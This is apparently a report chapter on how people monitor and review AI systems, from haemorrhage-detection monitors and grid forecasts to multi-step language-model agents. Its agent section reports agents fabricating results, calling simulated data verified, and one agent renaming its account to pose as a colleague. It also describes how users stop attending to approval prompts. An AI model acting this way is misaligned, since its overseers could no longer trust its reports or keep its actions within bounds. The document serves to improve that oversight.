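Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI Using an Ensembled Monitoring Model*, tested a monitor of this kind at Stanford. It checks a commercial product for detecting bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Hospitals can't see how the product works, so the researchers trained five models to do the same task, using 18,370 scans from a public dataset. The monitor runs all five on each new scan and counts how many give the same result as the product.

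They tested it on 2,919 scans, 45% of which showed a haemorrhage. The table groups the results by the product's answer and by whether all five models agreed with it.

| Product's answer | Agreement | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | All five agree | 632 | 21 | 3% |
| Haemorrhage | At least one disagrees | 151 | 39 | 21% |
| No haemorrhage | All five agree | 847 | 117 | 12% |
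| No haemorrhage | At least one disagrees | 697 | 415 | 37% |

Disagreement was a useful sign of error. The product was wrong in 35% of the scans where at least one model disagreed and in 8.5% of those where all five agreed. But all five models agreed with 138 of its 592 errors, including 117 missed haemorrhages. Most of these scans showed very faint bleeding or features that closely resembled it. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give doctors false confidence. Shared errors could be more likely if the product's developer used the same public dataset, but they don't know whether it did.

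Flagging every disagreement would have marked 45% of the scans, so the researchers set stricter thresholds with advice from radiologists. The monitor flags a "haemorrhage" answer if no more than two of the five models agree with it, and a "no haemorrhage" answer only if none do. The researchers then resampled the data to simulate settings where 30%, 15% or 5% of patients have a haemorrhage.

The flags were worthwhile for "haemorrhage" answers in every setting. In the 5% setting, correcting the flagged errors raised the accuracy of these answers by 38% relative to the product alone, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. When haemorrhages are rare, a large share of the product's positive answers are wrong, so a flag on a positive answer is more likely to be right.

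For "no haemorrhage" answers, the benefit disappeared as haemorrhages became rarer. At 5% prevalence, the product was already correct on about 98% of these scans. The flags raised accuracy by 0.41%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. Per 1,000 scans, they led to roughly four corrected errors and 14 needless reviews, so about two in nine flags were right. They caught only about a fifth of the haemorrhages the product had missed.

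These gains assume that a radiologist correctly resolves every flagged scan. No radiologists used the monitor in this test, so real gains would be smaller if busy doctors ignored flags or misjudged difficult scans. The policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) also reports that performance differed by patients' gender, age and race. A hospital would therefore need a track record for the monitor as well as for the product.

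### Learning where a system fails

Operators who see outcomes gradually learn a system's error boundary, which separates the conditions where it works from those where it fails. Simple boundaries are easier to learn. An inspector who reviews fog photographs every day will soon notice that the insulator classifier has trouble with them. A classifier that fails only when an insulator is wet and the sun is low is harder to learn, because the inspector sees about five such photographs a day and has to connect two conditions. Even in fog the classifier is right 92% of the time, so someone who checks only a few photographs may conclude that fog doesn't affect it. Showing past accuracy for each condition can help operators see the pattern sooner.

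An update can make this knowledge wrong. Suppose a new version of the classifier makes six errors a day instead of ten, with one in fog and five in clear weather. The inspector still reviews 80 fog photographs and 20 clear ones.

| Version | Errors in fog | Errors in clear weather | Caught by the inspector | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 8 | 2 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| New | 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 5.1 |

The classifier's accuracy rises from 99.5% to 99.7%, but so does the number of errors that get past the inspector. The inspector could restore the benefit by changing the sample, but first needs to know that the errors have moved.

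Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, established this problem experimentally. They showed that an update can improve an AI system's accuracy and still make the person and the system perform worse together. They introduced a measure of an update's compatibility with users' earlier experience:

Compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

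On three high-stakes classification tasks, ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues proposed adding a penalty for new errors:

Training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

With λ at zero, this is ordinary retraining. Raising λ makes the new version preserve more of the old one's correct answers, but sometimes lowers overall accuracy. The compatibility score can be misleading when errors are rare. If all five clear-weather errors in the example are new, compatibility is 1,985/1,990, or 99.7%, even though five of the new version's six errors are where the inspector has learned to trust the AI.

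*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method by fitting updates to individual users, since one person may depend on the system for cases that another never sees. Choosing the best of eight methods for each user improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by an average of 12.7% in one set of tests, but the gain varied widely, and three of the methods made the trade-off worse on average. The tests compared models, so they don't show whether people caught more errors.

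Frequent updates make the problem harder, and Endsley notes that learning systems may change daily, weekly or monthly. A control room that buys its software usually can't set λ, but its staff can run the old and new versions on the same logged cases before switching. The display can then list the conditions where the new version makes errors that the old one didn't. "Now less reliable on brown glass insulators in clear weather" is much more useful to an inspector than "accuracy improved to 99.7%".

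### Measuring what operators know about reliability

Experimenters can use a simulator to test whether operators understand a system's reliability. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, experimenters pause a simulation at random moments and ask people about the current situation. Sanneman and Shah propose using the same method to test what people know about an AI system's behaviour. In their example, an engineer monitoring a planetary rover answers questions about its battery level, the power needed to reach the next site, and whether the battery will last.

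A grid operator could answer similar questions about the forecasting model. The table shows an invented set of answers from a Friday at 17:30.

| Question | Operator's answer | Prediction log |
|---|---|---|
| When did the model issue the current forecast? | 17:00 | 17:00 |
| How accurate have the 18:00 forecasts been since Monday? | Within 100 MW | About 295 MW too low on average |
| At which hour tonight is a large error most likely? | 20:00 | 18:00 |

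This operator knows the current output but not how reliable it is or where it is likely to fail. A manager who asked only about the forecast would miss this gap.

Experimenters should score an operator's answer about when the model is likely to fail against the model's record under those conditions, not against a single outcome. An operator who names 18:00 may be right even if that evening's forecast turns out to be accurate. A few pauses for questions also give only a rough estimate of awareness across a whole control room. If ten operators answer six questions each and get 45 of the 60 right, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and more if some operators are consistently better than others.

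The pauses can affect the results, because operators may start watching for errors after the first question about them. Mixing these questions with others about the grid makes this less likely. The method also works only in a simulator, because operators can't pause a live grid.

Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier, and several researchers use such ratings. In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict nuclear operators' scores on the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a self-rating questionnaire. Its average error was 13.8%. Chen and colleagues want to monitor awareness continuously, which can't be done by pausing a simulation. But even if the network predicted SART scores perfectly, it would only be predicting how aware operators think they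 are. Endsley's meta-analysis showed that this is a poor guide to how aware they really are.

Self-ratings are still useful alongside test answers. If two operators each answer only three of ten reliability questions correctly, the one who rates their knowledge of the model as 6 out of 7 probably won't look for the track record on the display, while the one who rates it as 2 already has a reason to look.

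## Running reviews on shift and acting on the results

Every check takes time that an operator could spend on the process. The people running a control room therefore have to decide in advance which outputs operators check before acting, which ones an analyst checks later, and which checks can be dropped on a busy evening.

### A routine for one control room

Suppose the grid control room uses the hourly load forecast and a language-model tool that summarises alarms. Operators work twelve-hour shifts, and managers set aside 30 minutes of each shift for review. This is an invented timetable:

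| When | Who | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new forecast | Operator | Check the age of the inputs and compare the figure with the fallback | 12 checks of 30 seconds |
| Before a costly or irreversible action | Operator | Compare the output with independent evidence | About 3 checks of 4 minutes |
| Mid-shift | Operator | Read a summary of the shift's errors, largest first | 4 minutes |
| Handover | Both operators | Go through the open findings | 8 minutes |
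| Each day | Analyst | Check a random sample, any checks the operators skipped, and open findings | 90 minutes |
| Each month | Operators, engineers and supplier | Discuss the track record, repairs and planned updates | 2 hours |

Operators check an output immediately only if the result could change what they do in the next few hours. Checks of alarm summaries mostly have to wait, because comparing one summary with 300 raw alarms, at five seconds an alarm, takes 25 minutes, nearly all the time allowed for reviews in a shift. The operator can read the raw alarms for the equipment they are about to switch, and the analyst can check two randomly chosen summaries the next day.

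In a storm, the operator drops the hourly checks and the mid-shift summary but keeps the checks before irreversible actions. The software should record what the operator skipped so that the analyst can do it later. Otherwise most reviewed outputs would come from quiet shifts, and the tools would look more reliable than they are in a storm. If operators skip checks on most shifts, managers need to shorten the list or add staff.

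CISA recommends written procedures for AI-related work and regular review sessions with suppliers, governance boards and operators, but it doesn't say how often to meet. A monthly meeting suits an hourly forecast, but a plant that gets four maintenance warnings a month would have little new to discuss and could meet quarterly.

Operators should pass findings to the next shift in writing. A useful entry might read: "18:00 forecast about 290 MW low on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Cause unknown. Engineer told at 19:10. Hold 300 MW extra until further notice." It gives the next operator the evidence and the current precaution, and shows that an engineer already knows. The best evidence for structured handovers comes from medicine. Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced a standard handover, with training, at nine children's hospitals, and medical errors fell by 23%. They compared the hospitals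 before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed.

### Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer

An operator who has already seen a forecast of 9,400 megawatts can't easily produce an independent estimate. Operators can avoid this by writing down their own figure before they look at the forecast.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step didn't slow them down. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including deciding first. These reduced over-reliance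 more than explanations alone did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

The radiologists became more independent of the AI, but not clearly better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. If a system is right 99.5% of the time, an operator who disagrees with it more often will mostly be disagreeing with correct outputs. The practice also takes time in a control room, where twelve two-minute estimates would use 24 of the shift's 30 minutes.

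To reduce the work, operators can make one independent estimate per shift, for an hour the software picks at random. Two shifts a day produce about 60 estimates a month, enough to give the operators a record of their own accuracy. If their estimates are off by 250 megawatts on average and the model's by 92, a disagreement of 200 megawatts is weak evidence against the model. Making the estimates also keeps operators in practice for days when the model is unavailable.

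### Planting known errors

In threat image projection, airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that the weapon was not real. This lets managers directly measure how many weapons each screener misses, which they could not do with real weapons because those are so rare.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped cancer cases into radiologists' ordinary breast-screening work. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% when they read the same cases in a set where half the women had cancer. A test in which cancers are common would therefore have made the radiologists look much better than they were in their ordinary work.

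The insulator inspector's employer could do the same by planting five wrong conclusions among the 100 the inspector reviews each day. After a month, the inspector has seen 150 planted errors. If they caught 120, their detection rate is 80%, give or take about six points. Suppose they also found 11 real errors among the other 2,850 photographs. Dividing 11 by 0.8 gives an estimate of about 14 real errors, and the employer can use 14 instead of 11 to estimate the classifier's error rate.

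Planting also makes errors more common, from one review in 200 to about one in 18. The inspector may then catch more real errors, as people did in the experiments with short bursts of common targets. The inspector will probably raise more false alarms too. The planted cases take up 5% of the review time. If engineers make them too obvious, the measured detection rate will be too high, so past errors are better material than invented ones.

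The greatest danger of planting errors is that someone acts on one. A false forecast on a live display could lead an operator to schedule the wrong power stations. Planted cases therefore belong in a review queue or a simulator, and the software must reveal each one as soon as the reviewer has answered and leave it out of the prediction log.

### Rotating reviewers

Organisations rotate reviewers to keep attention fresh and to bring in people who know different things. The evidence that rotation does either is indirect.

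A trial in breast screening casts doubt on the first reason, at least for images that stay in view. English breast-screening centres have two people read each mammogram. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the second reader at 46 centres work through some batches in reverse order, so that the two readers would tire on different cases. Among almost 1.2 million women, this made no significant difference to the number of cancers found. Rotation may help more with live displays, where a brief error disappears from view.

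Adding a second reviewer is not a safe substitute for rotation. Cymek found that people who shared the monitoring of an automated system with a partner checked it less (*Four Eyes Don't See More Than Two, if Everyone Turns a Blind Eye*, 2018). One named person should be responsible for each review, even if that person changes every week.

Rotating reviewers makes slowly developing errors harder to notice. If three people review the 18:00 forecast on three successive days, each sees one shortfall of about 290 megawatts and may put it down to chance. A new reviewer also has to learn where the system fails. Keeping the same analyst on the monthly review while rotating the daily reviewers reduces both problems.

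### After-action review

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. A group compares what was supposed to happen with what did happen, discusses why, and agrees what to change. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit overall.

Dodge and colleagues adapted the method for one person assessing an AI system. A facilitator explains the rules of the review and the system's objective. For each decision, the assessor then says what should happen, watches what happens, explains why, and says what they would change. At the end, the assessor draws lessons from all the decisions.

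Researchers tried this kind of review with an AI player in a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. In their first study, 11 students who knew such games each spent about 50 minutes reviewing eight decisions. Many said that the questions organised their thinking, and only one said they didn't help. But several thought the AI player had a long-term plan, although it looked only two moves ahead.

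In the second study, 22 students reviewed seven decisions each. Half saw the AI player's predictions of future moves, and half saw only its ratings of the currently available moves. Those who saw the predictions made 48 comments that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the others. They could also identify predictions that turned out false. Every participant in both studies used the review method, so neither study shows whether it finds more faults than an unstructured review.

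*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) filled this gap with a controlled experiment. A coin toss assigned 33 people to use the method and 32 to work without it. None had studied AI. In two-hour video sessions, everyone watched the same game, saw the same explanations and looked for faults at two decision points, which together contained ten known faults. Both groups predicted the AI's next move and described what it did. The group using the method also had to explain why it happened and what they would change. They had to finish each part of the explanation before moving to the next, and could label the faults they reported.

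| | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real faults | 18% | 12% |

Khanna and colleagues scored partly correct reports, so the percentages are average scores. They say people using the method were almost six times as likely to find a given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. People using the method found about three times as many faults as those without it, going by the percentages in the table.

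This is a large improvement, but even with the method, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults, and most of their reports were wrong. They also spent significantly longer on the task, so extra time may explain some of the gain. The researchers had enlarged some faults that were too subtle to notice in pilot tests. Everyone also knew that the AI player would lose and that their job was to find out what it did wrong. Investigators have similar knowledge after an outage, but operators on an ordinary shift don't.

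The first study's eight decisions took about six minutes each, plus an hour of introduction and questions. A control room has time for this after an outage or near miss, but not for every forecast. Reviewers also already know the outcome, which can make an error look more obvious than it was, so they should work from what the display showed at the time. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool that replays a mission from the person's and the AI's points of view side by side and lets the person question a language model about the mission. Someone has to check the model's answers against the log.

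### From a finding to a repair

Suppose that at 15:00 the meters show 8,900 megawatts and the forecast for that hour was 7,600. The operator notes the error, switches to the fallback for the next few hours and calls an engineer.

To confirm the finding, the engineer first checks that the meters are right and examines the saved inputs. One temperature reading has not changed since 12:40. Rerunning the same version of the model with the correct temperature gives 8,750 megawatts, so the frozen feed explains most of the error.

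Next, the engineer searches the log for other periods when a temperature reading stayed the same for an hour, to check whether the fault is a single event or a recurring one. The search finds four more in six months. Nobody noticed three of them because they occurred at night, when the frozen reading happened to be close to the real temperature.

Users need a warning that names the condition, such as "Do not use the forecast if a temperature reading is over an hour old." If an error could cause serious harm, the warning should go out before the engineer has confirmed the cause, because a mistaken warning can be withdrawn the same afternoon.

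Restricting the system is often better than switching it off. In the earlier load table, the model did worse than "same as yesterday" only at 18:00 and 19:00. Using yesterday's load for those two hours would have reduced the mean absolute error from 92 megawatts to 64. Analysts should test this rule on other days, because they chose those two hours after seeing the results.

If the model fails under many conditions, or nobody knows which ones, the control room has to use the fallback all the time. CISA wants incident plans to explain how to bypass or replace a failed AI system. It also recommends thresholds for switching to a fallback but gives no numbers. A control room could, for example, switch to the fallback when the model's average error over six hours exceeds 250 megawatts, and return to the model only after engineers have found and fixed the cause. If it returned as soon as the error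 fell below 250 megawatts, operators could switch back and forth all day.

A fallback works only if people can still use it. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills. Regular practice may also improve monitoring. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy handed an automated monitoring task back to people for ten minutes, after which those people caught more of the automation's failures. Scheduling an hour on the fallback each week would provide similar practice, though the forecast would be less accurate for that hour.

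The supplier may know about a fault before the operator does. If 50 sites use the product and the fault appears about once a year at each, one operator waits about a year to see it, while the supplier could hear of it about once a week. CISA therefore says that suppliers should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. It also recommends contracts that specify when AI features can be disabled and leave that decision to the operator. The guidance is voluntary, so a buyer who wants these terms has to negotiate them.

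### Restoring service

After a repair, the model may produce ten correct outputs in a row. If the fault affected one output in 200, a model that still had the fault would do the same 95% of the time. An engineer who thought the repair had a 50% chance of having worked should now think the chance is 51%. Raising that to 95% would take about 600 correct outputs in a row.

Testing under the condition that triggers the fault is much faster. If the insulator classifier was wrong in 8% of fog photographs, classifying 36 of them correctly is as good evidence that the repair worked as classifying 600 ordinary photographs correctly. If a frozen temperature reading always causes a large daytime error, replaying the five recorded episodes with the repaired software is a strong test. Engineers should also replay normal days to check for new errors. They should then run the repaired system silently alongside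 the fallback before operators rely on it again.

These numbers apply when errors are independent. If a fault instead causes errors in random episodes, averaging one a month, 168 correct hourly forecasts cover only a week, and an unrepaired system has a 79% chance of getting through a week without an episode. Three months without one would be reasonable evidence that the repair worked.

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC want developers to decide when and how control can return to an AI system after a person has taken over. They also suggest training operators in the procedure for returning control. Their paper does not specify the criteria, so each plant has to write its own.

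### Faults that engineers can't reproduce

An engineer who runs the same input 20 times and gets the right answer each time hasn't shown that the operator was mistaken. If a language model gives the wrong answer once in 500 runs, 20 runs will all be correct 96% of the time. The test may also lack whatever caused the error, such as a busy server or a sensor fault that lasted ten minutes.

The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine with conventional software, shows what can happen when a hospital resumes using equipment after tests fail to reproduce a fault. In March 1986, it gave a patient in Tyler, Texas, a massive overdose (Leveson and Turner, 1993). Engineers tested it, couldn't reproduce the fault, and found nothing wrong. The hospital began treating patients with it again on 7 April, and four days later it overdosed a second patient. Both men died. The hospital's physicist and the machine's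 operator then reproduced the fault, which appeared only when the operator edited the treatment settings very quickly.

A fault that nobody has reproduced should therefore stay open in the log, with its inputs, time, software version and any unusual conditions. If someone closes it, the next operator to see the fault will report it as new, and nobody will notice that it is recurring. Engineers can meanwhile record more data, such as server load, in case the fault recurs. They can close the entry once they have found and repaired the cause, or if the fault has not recurred after a period in which it probably would have.

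Open entries accumulate, and an operator can't read 60 of them at handover. The handover list should contain only the entries that need a precaution on that shift, and the analyst can keep the rest. Whether to keep using the system while an error remains unexplained depends on the possible harm. A single unexplained error in a forecast may justify some extra reserve, but a hospital should stop using a system that controls radiation doses after one such error.

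### Outputs that nobody can check in time

Reviews help only if someone has time to act on the results. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort AI systems by how much damage a failure could do and how autonomous the system is. When a failure could seriously affect safety, they distinguish systems whose outputs people can verify before acting from those whose outputs people can't verify within a reasonable time.

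A system that helps to design or maintain safety equipment is in the verifiable group. The regulators want a robust check of every output, because an unnoticed error could still do serious harm. AI that optimises control or protection algorithms is in the other group, because a person might be able to check its outputs but not quickly enough. Either this AI has to work properly, or more robust equipment has to limit the damage when it doesn't.

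The regulators classify whole applications, but in a grid control room the category can change with the situation. An operator has hours to check a forecast for this evening. Checking an alarm summary takes 25 minutes. The operator has that time on a quiet afternoon, but not when a line has tripped and they have two minutes to respond. In that case, they need a simple alarm display that doesn't depend on the language model.

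One objection to reviewing fast systems at all is that an action's effects are over by the time anyone reviews it. For example, an AI controller might set the output of a large battery every four seconds, or 21,600 times a day.

The National Academies committee accepts this point about individual actions. It describes supervision "on the loop", where nobody expects people to monitor or intervene before an error occurs. People may still be able to turn the automation off or change its behaviour in what the committee calls an outer control loop. In the battery example, the controller runs the inner loop every four seconds, and people run the outer loop by changing the controller's limits, its software or the conditions for using it.

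Outer-loop review can't prevent the first error, but it can reduce the number that follow. Suppose an update makes one battery action in 1,000 harmful, or about 22 a day, and every review finds the fault. If the update can happen at any time between reviews, an average of about 76 harmful actions will occur before a weekly review finds the fault, compared with about 11 before a daily review.

Whether 11 is acceptable depends on what each one does. If they slightly shorten the battery's life, daily review may be enough. If a single one could injure a technician or black out a district, no review schedule is adequate, and the objection succeeds. Protection then has to act as fast as the controller. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest using conventional systems to limit the AI's outputs. If every output within those limits is safe, operators can rely on the limits instead of the AI. CISA urges caution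 with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators know about them.

### Legal duties

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some of these practices for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. A load forecast used only for scheduling may not count as a safety component, so a grid operator needs legal advice on each system.

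Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or override them, and stop the system.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. It must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. That is a short minimum for intermittent faults, as ERCOT reported that some errors behind abnormal prices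 could go undetected for longer.

Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. An operator's prediction log is an obvious source of this data. None of the three articles sets a number of reviews, an acceptable error rate or a fallback threshold.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 72 is in a separate chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems,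 so it presumably has no practical effect before those dates.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance in December 2024 on planned changes to AI medical devices. A manufacturer can describe which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and how it will inform users. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The guidance is not binding and concerns manufacturers, so a hospital still has to organise its own reviews.

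US law makes a distinction similar to the nuclear regulators'. Since 2016 it has exempted some decision-support software from medical-device regulation if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

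## Reviewing agents that work through many steps

An operator reviewing a load forecast compares one number with one outcome, but a language-model agent produces many steps to review. The agent is a language model with access to tools such as file searches, databases and commands. It chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next, often dozens of times before it answers.

Suppose the control room asks an agent how much reserve to hold this evening. At step 4 of 50, the agent opens last Thursday's weather file instead of today's and notes a high of 24 °C, when today's forecast is 33 °C. It uses this temperature to calculate a peak load of 8,900 megawatts, finds that the scheduled power stations can cover it, and recommends leaving a gas turbine off. Every figure in the report follows from the same 24 °C, so an operator who only checks whether the figures agree with each other will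 miss the error. To find it, the operator has to trace the temperature back to the file it came from.

### How errors add up

If each step of a task goes wrong with probability p, and errors are independent and never repaired, an agent has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n steps without an error. This is the same formula given earlier for a run of clean reviews. An agent whose steps each succeed 99% of the time would complete about 61% of 50-step tasks without an error (0.99⁵⁰). If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, that would rise to about 95%.

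Both assumptions are often wrong. Agents repair some of their errors, for example by trying another location after a file fails to open. If an agent repairs 80% of its errors before they affect anything, lasting errors occur in 0.2% of steps, and about 90% of tasks succeed.

Errors can also lead to more errors. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which language models based further false claims on an early one. In another, researchers inserted wrong steps into a model's working text, and its accuracy on later steps fell. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering did not.

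How this changes the 61% depends on what the 1% measures. If it is the chance of a first error at each step, 61% of tasks are still free of errors, because errors can spread only after the first one occurs. If it is the average over all steps, a 50-step task contains half an error on average, and when errors come in groups of five, 90% of tasks are free of them. The operator then sees fewer bad tasks, but the errors in each one may support each other. Accuracy per step is therefore a poor guide to an agent's reliability, and the log should also record whether each whole task succeeded.

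### A recorded coding session

Yan and colleagues describe a session from AgentLogs, a collection of recordings of coding agents at work, in which an agent worked on a code library called Azure SDK for Java. After 5.3 minutes, the agent tried and failed to read a script at the wrong location, although its own earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that the project lacked authenticated setup for npm, a tool that installs JavaScript packages, although it had already inspected source code that showed this setup before the installation command.

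Software can detect and display the error that the failed read produced, but the false claim produced no error, so a reviewer would have had to compare it with the source code to catch it. A programmer who accepted the claim might have spent time adding a setup that already existed. Reading the log as it was written would have been difficult, because its numbering advances by 105 entries between the failed read and the false claim, an average of one every 1.7 seconds.

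The recording doesn't show that the first error caused the second. But if earlier errors help to predict later ones, it would make sense for someone who sees a failed read to check the agent's next claims more closely.

### Do earlier errors predict later ones?

Yan and colleagues tested this on 163 AgentLogs sessions from five software projects. Reviewers had marked 50 action errors, such as the failed read, and 111 state errors, such as the false claim about npm. The researchers compared two statistical models. One predicted the rate of errors from the project, the type of language model and the time since the session began. The other, a Hawkes model, added the history of errors:

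Error rate now = background rate + Σ weight × e^(−time since earlier error ÷ τ)

The sum covers all earlier errors in the session, and τ sets how quickly their influence fades. The researchers used four values of τ, from 0.8 to 3.2 minutes, and fitted the weights separately for each project and kind of error. They fitted both models to 85 sessions and tested them on 78 other sessions, mostly later, which contained 52 errors in total.

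The model with error history predicted the test sessions better. Its log likelihood, a measure of how probable the model made the observed events, was 15.3 higher (90% interval 6.1 to 25.2). About 10 of that came from predicting when errors would occur and 5 from predicting which kind. Averaged over the 52 errors, the likelihood was about 1.34 times as high per error, a useful but modest gain.

A second test used 950 runs of ODCV-Bench, a set of multi-step tasks with conflicting goals. Agents made detectable execution failures, such as calling a tool without a required argument, in 270 of 9,017 decisions. These failures occurred in only 159 runs. If they had been independent and the runs equally long, about 240 runs would have contained at least one. Some tasks are harder than others, which would also cause clustering, but error history improved predictions even after the researchers controlled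 for the task and the language model.

The evidence is still tentative. Yan and colleagues call both analyses exploratory. An earlier test on 26 AgentLogs sessions gave a smaller gain, with a 95% interval that included zero, and they enlarged the test set after seeing the data. Only 23 of the 52 test errors followed another error in the same session. The reviewers also labelled errors with hindsight, while an operator can react only to errors already detected.

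The researchers then used a simulation to study when a person should take control. A policy that used error history did better than leaving either the person or the AI permanently in charge. But the researchers built the simulation on the assumption that checking reduces later errors, so its results aren't evidence that checking does so in practice. For now, it is reasonable to verify an agent's next few claims after detecting an error, though the error doesn't prove that those claims are wrong.

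### Where errors enter

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs, most of which involved several agents working together on question-answering tasks. They used a language model to read each run in full and record where the error entered, what happened to it and which checks could have caught it.

The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible much later. In 42% of runs, the original error was that an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a lookup result it had never obtained, and in 11% it misread or ignored a result.

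In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, whose job was to verify distances to gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Even when agents acted on the evidence, they never fully removed the error. They usually chose a different next action but kept the false claim that had led to the old one.

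The table shows some of the checks that the language model classified as able to detect the errors. More than one check could detect the same error.

| Check | Could have reached the error | Was the most direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads unused evidence | 74% of runs | 11 runs |
| Written task definition, fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Comparing claims with the actual files, pages or systems | 43% | 17 runs |
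| Rule that stops an agent when it makes no progress | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | None |
| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |

Returning the agents to a saved state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated the error.

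These percentages come from judging records, and nobody reran the tasks with the checks in place. No person independently repeated the annotation, although in the 88 runs that had a human label, the recorded origin was within one step of it 59% of the time. The study also covers only failed runs. If successful runs contain contradictory evidence nearly as often, a judge that flags every contradiction will raise many false alarms.

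### Four ways to review an agent

An operator can approve every step, watch the agent and interrupt it, review its work at checkpoints, or check only the result. The table compares these four options for the reserve task. The times are invented and are based on the agent taking ten minutes to complete its 50 steps, not counting pauses for review.

| Method | Operator's time | First chance to catch the wrong weather file |
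|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | 50 checks of 15 seconds, or 12.5 minutes | Step 4 |
| Watch and interrupt | 10 minutes | Step 4, if the operator reads fast enough |
| Three checkpoints, the first at step 10 | 3 checks of 2 minutes, or 6 minutes | Step 10 |
| Check only the result | 3 minutes | Step 50 |

Approving every step gives the operator the earliest chance to catch an error but also the most work. After step 4, it gives little protection against this error, because the operator is approving actions and the mistake is in a fact those actions rely on. Each of the remaining 46 requests is reasonable if the peak really is 24 °C.

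Wang and colleagues describe another case, in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code, copy it and start a server. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. An operator approving each step could have blocked the renaming. An operator watching the agent work could have noticed that it had stopped making progress. At a checkpoint, the operator could have asked who had received the message. An operator who checked only the result would have seen that there was no server, but might never have learned about the renamed account.

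A final answer may not come from the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Wang and colleagues found this with a text search, so the finding doesn't depend on the language model's judgement.

Checkpoints are a good compromise if the operator reviews the facts the agent is about to use as well as its plan. An entry such as "Peak temperature 24 °C, from last Thursday's weather file" lets the operator spot the error in a few seconds. The first checkpoint should come early. In runs like those Wang and colleagues studied, roughly half of the errors enter in the first 18% of the steps. In a 50-step task that is by about step 9, so a checkpoint at step 10 would come after them. The operator has to find the rest at later checkpoints,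 and any irreversible action still needs separate approval.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests, and people stop paying close attention as the requests mount up. The acceptance rate doesn't prove inattention, since a careful user would also accept 93% if 93% of the actions were sound. Someone would have to check whether the 7% that users refuse are the unsound ones.

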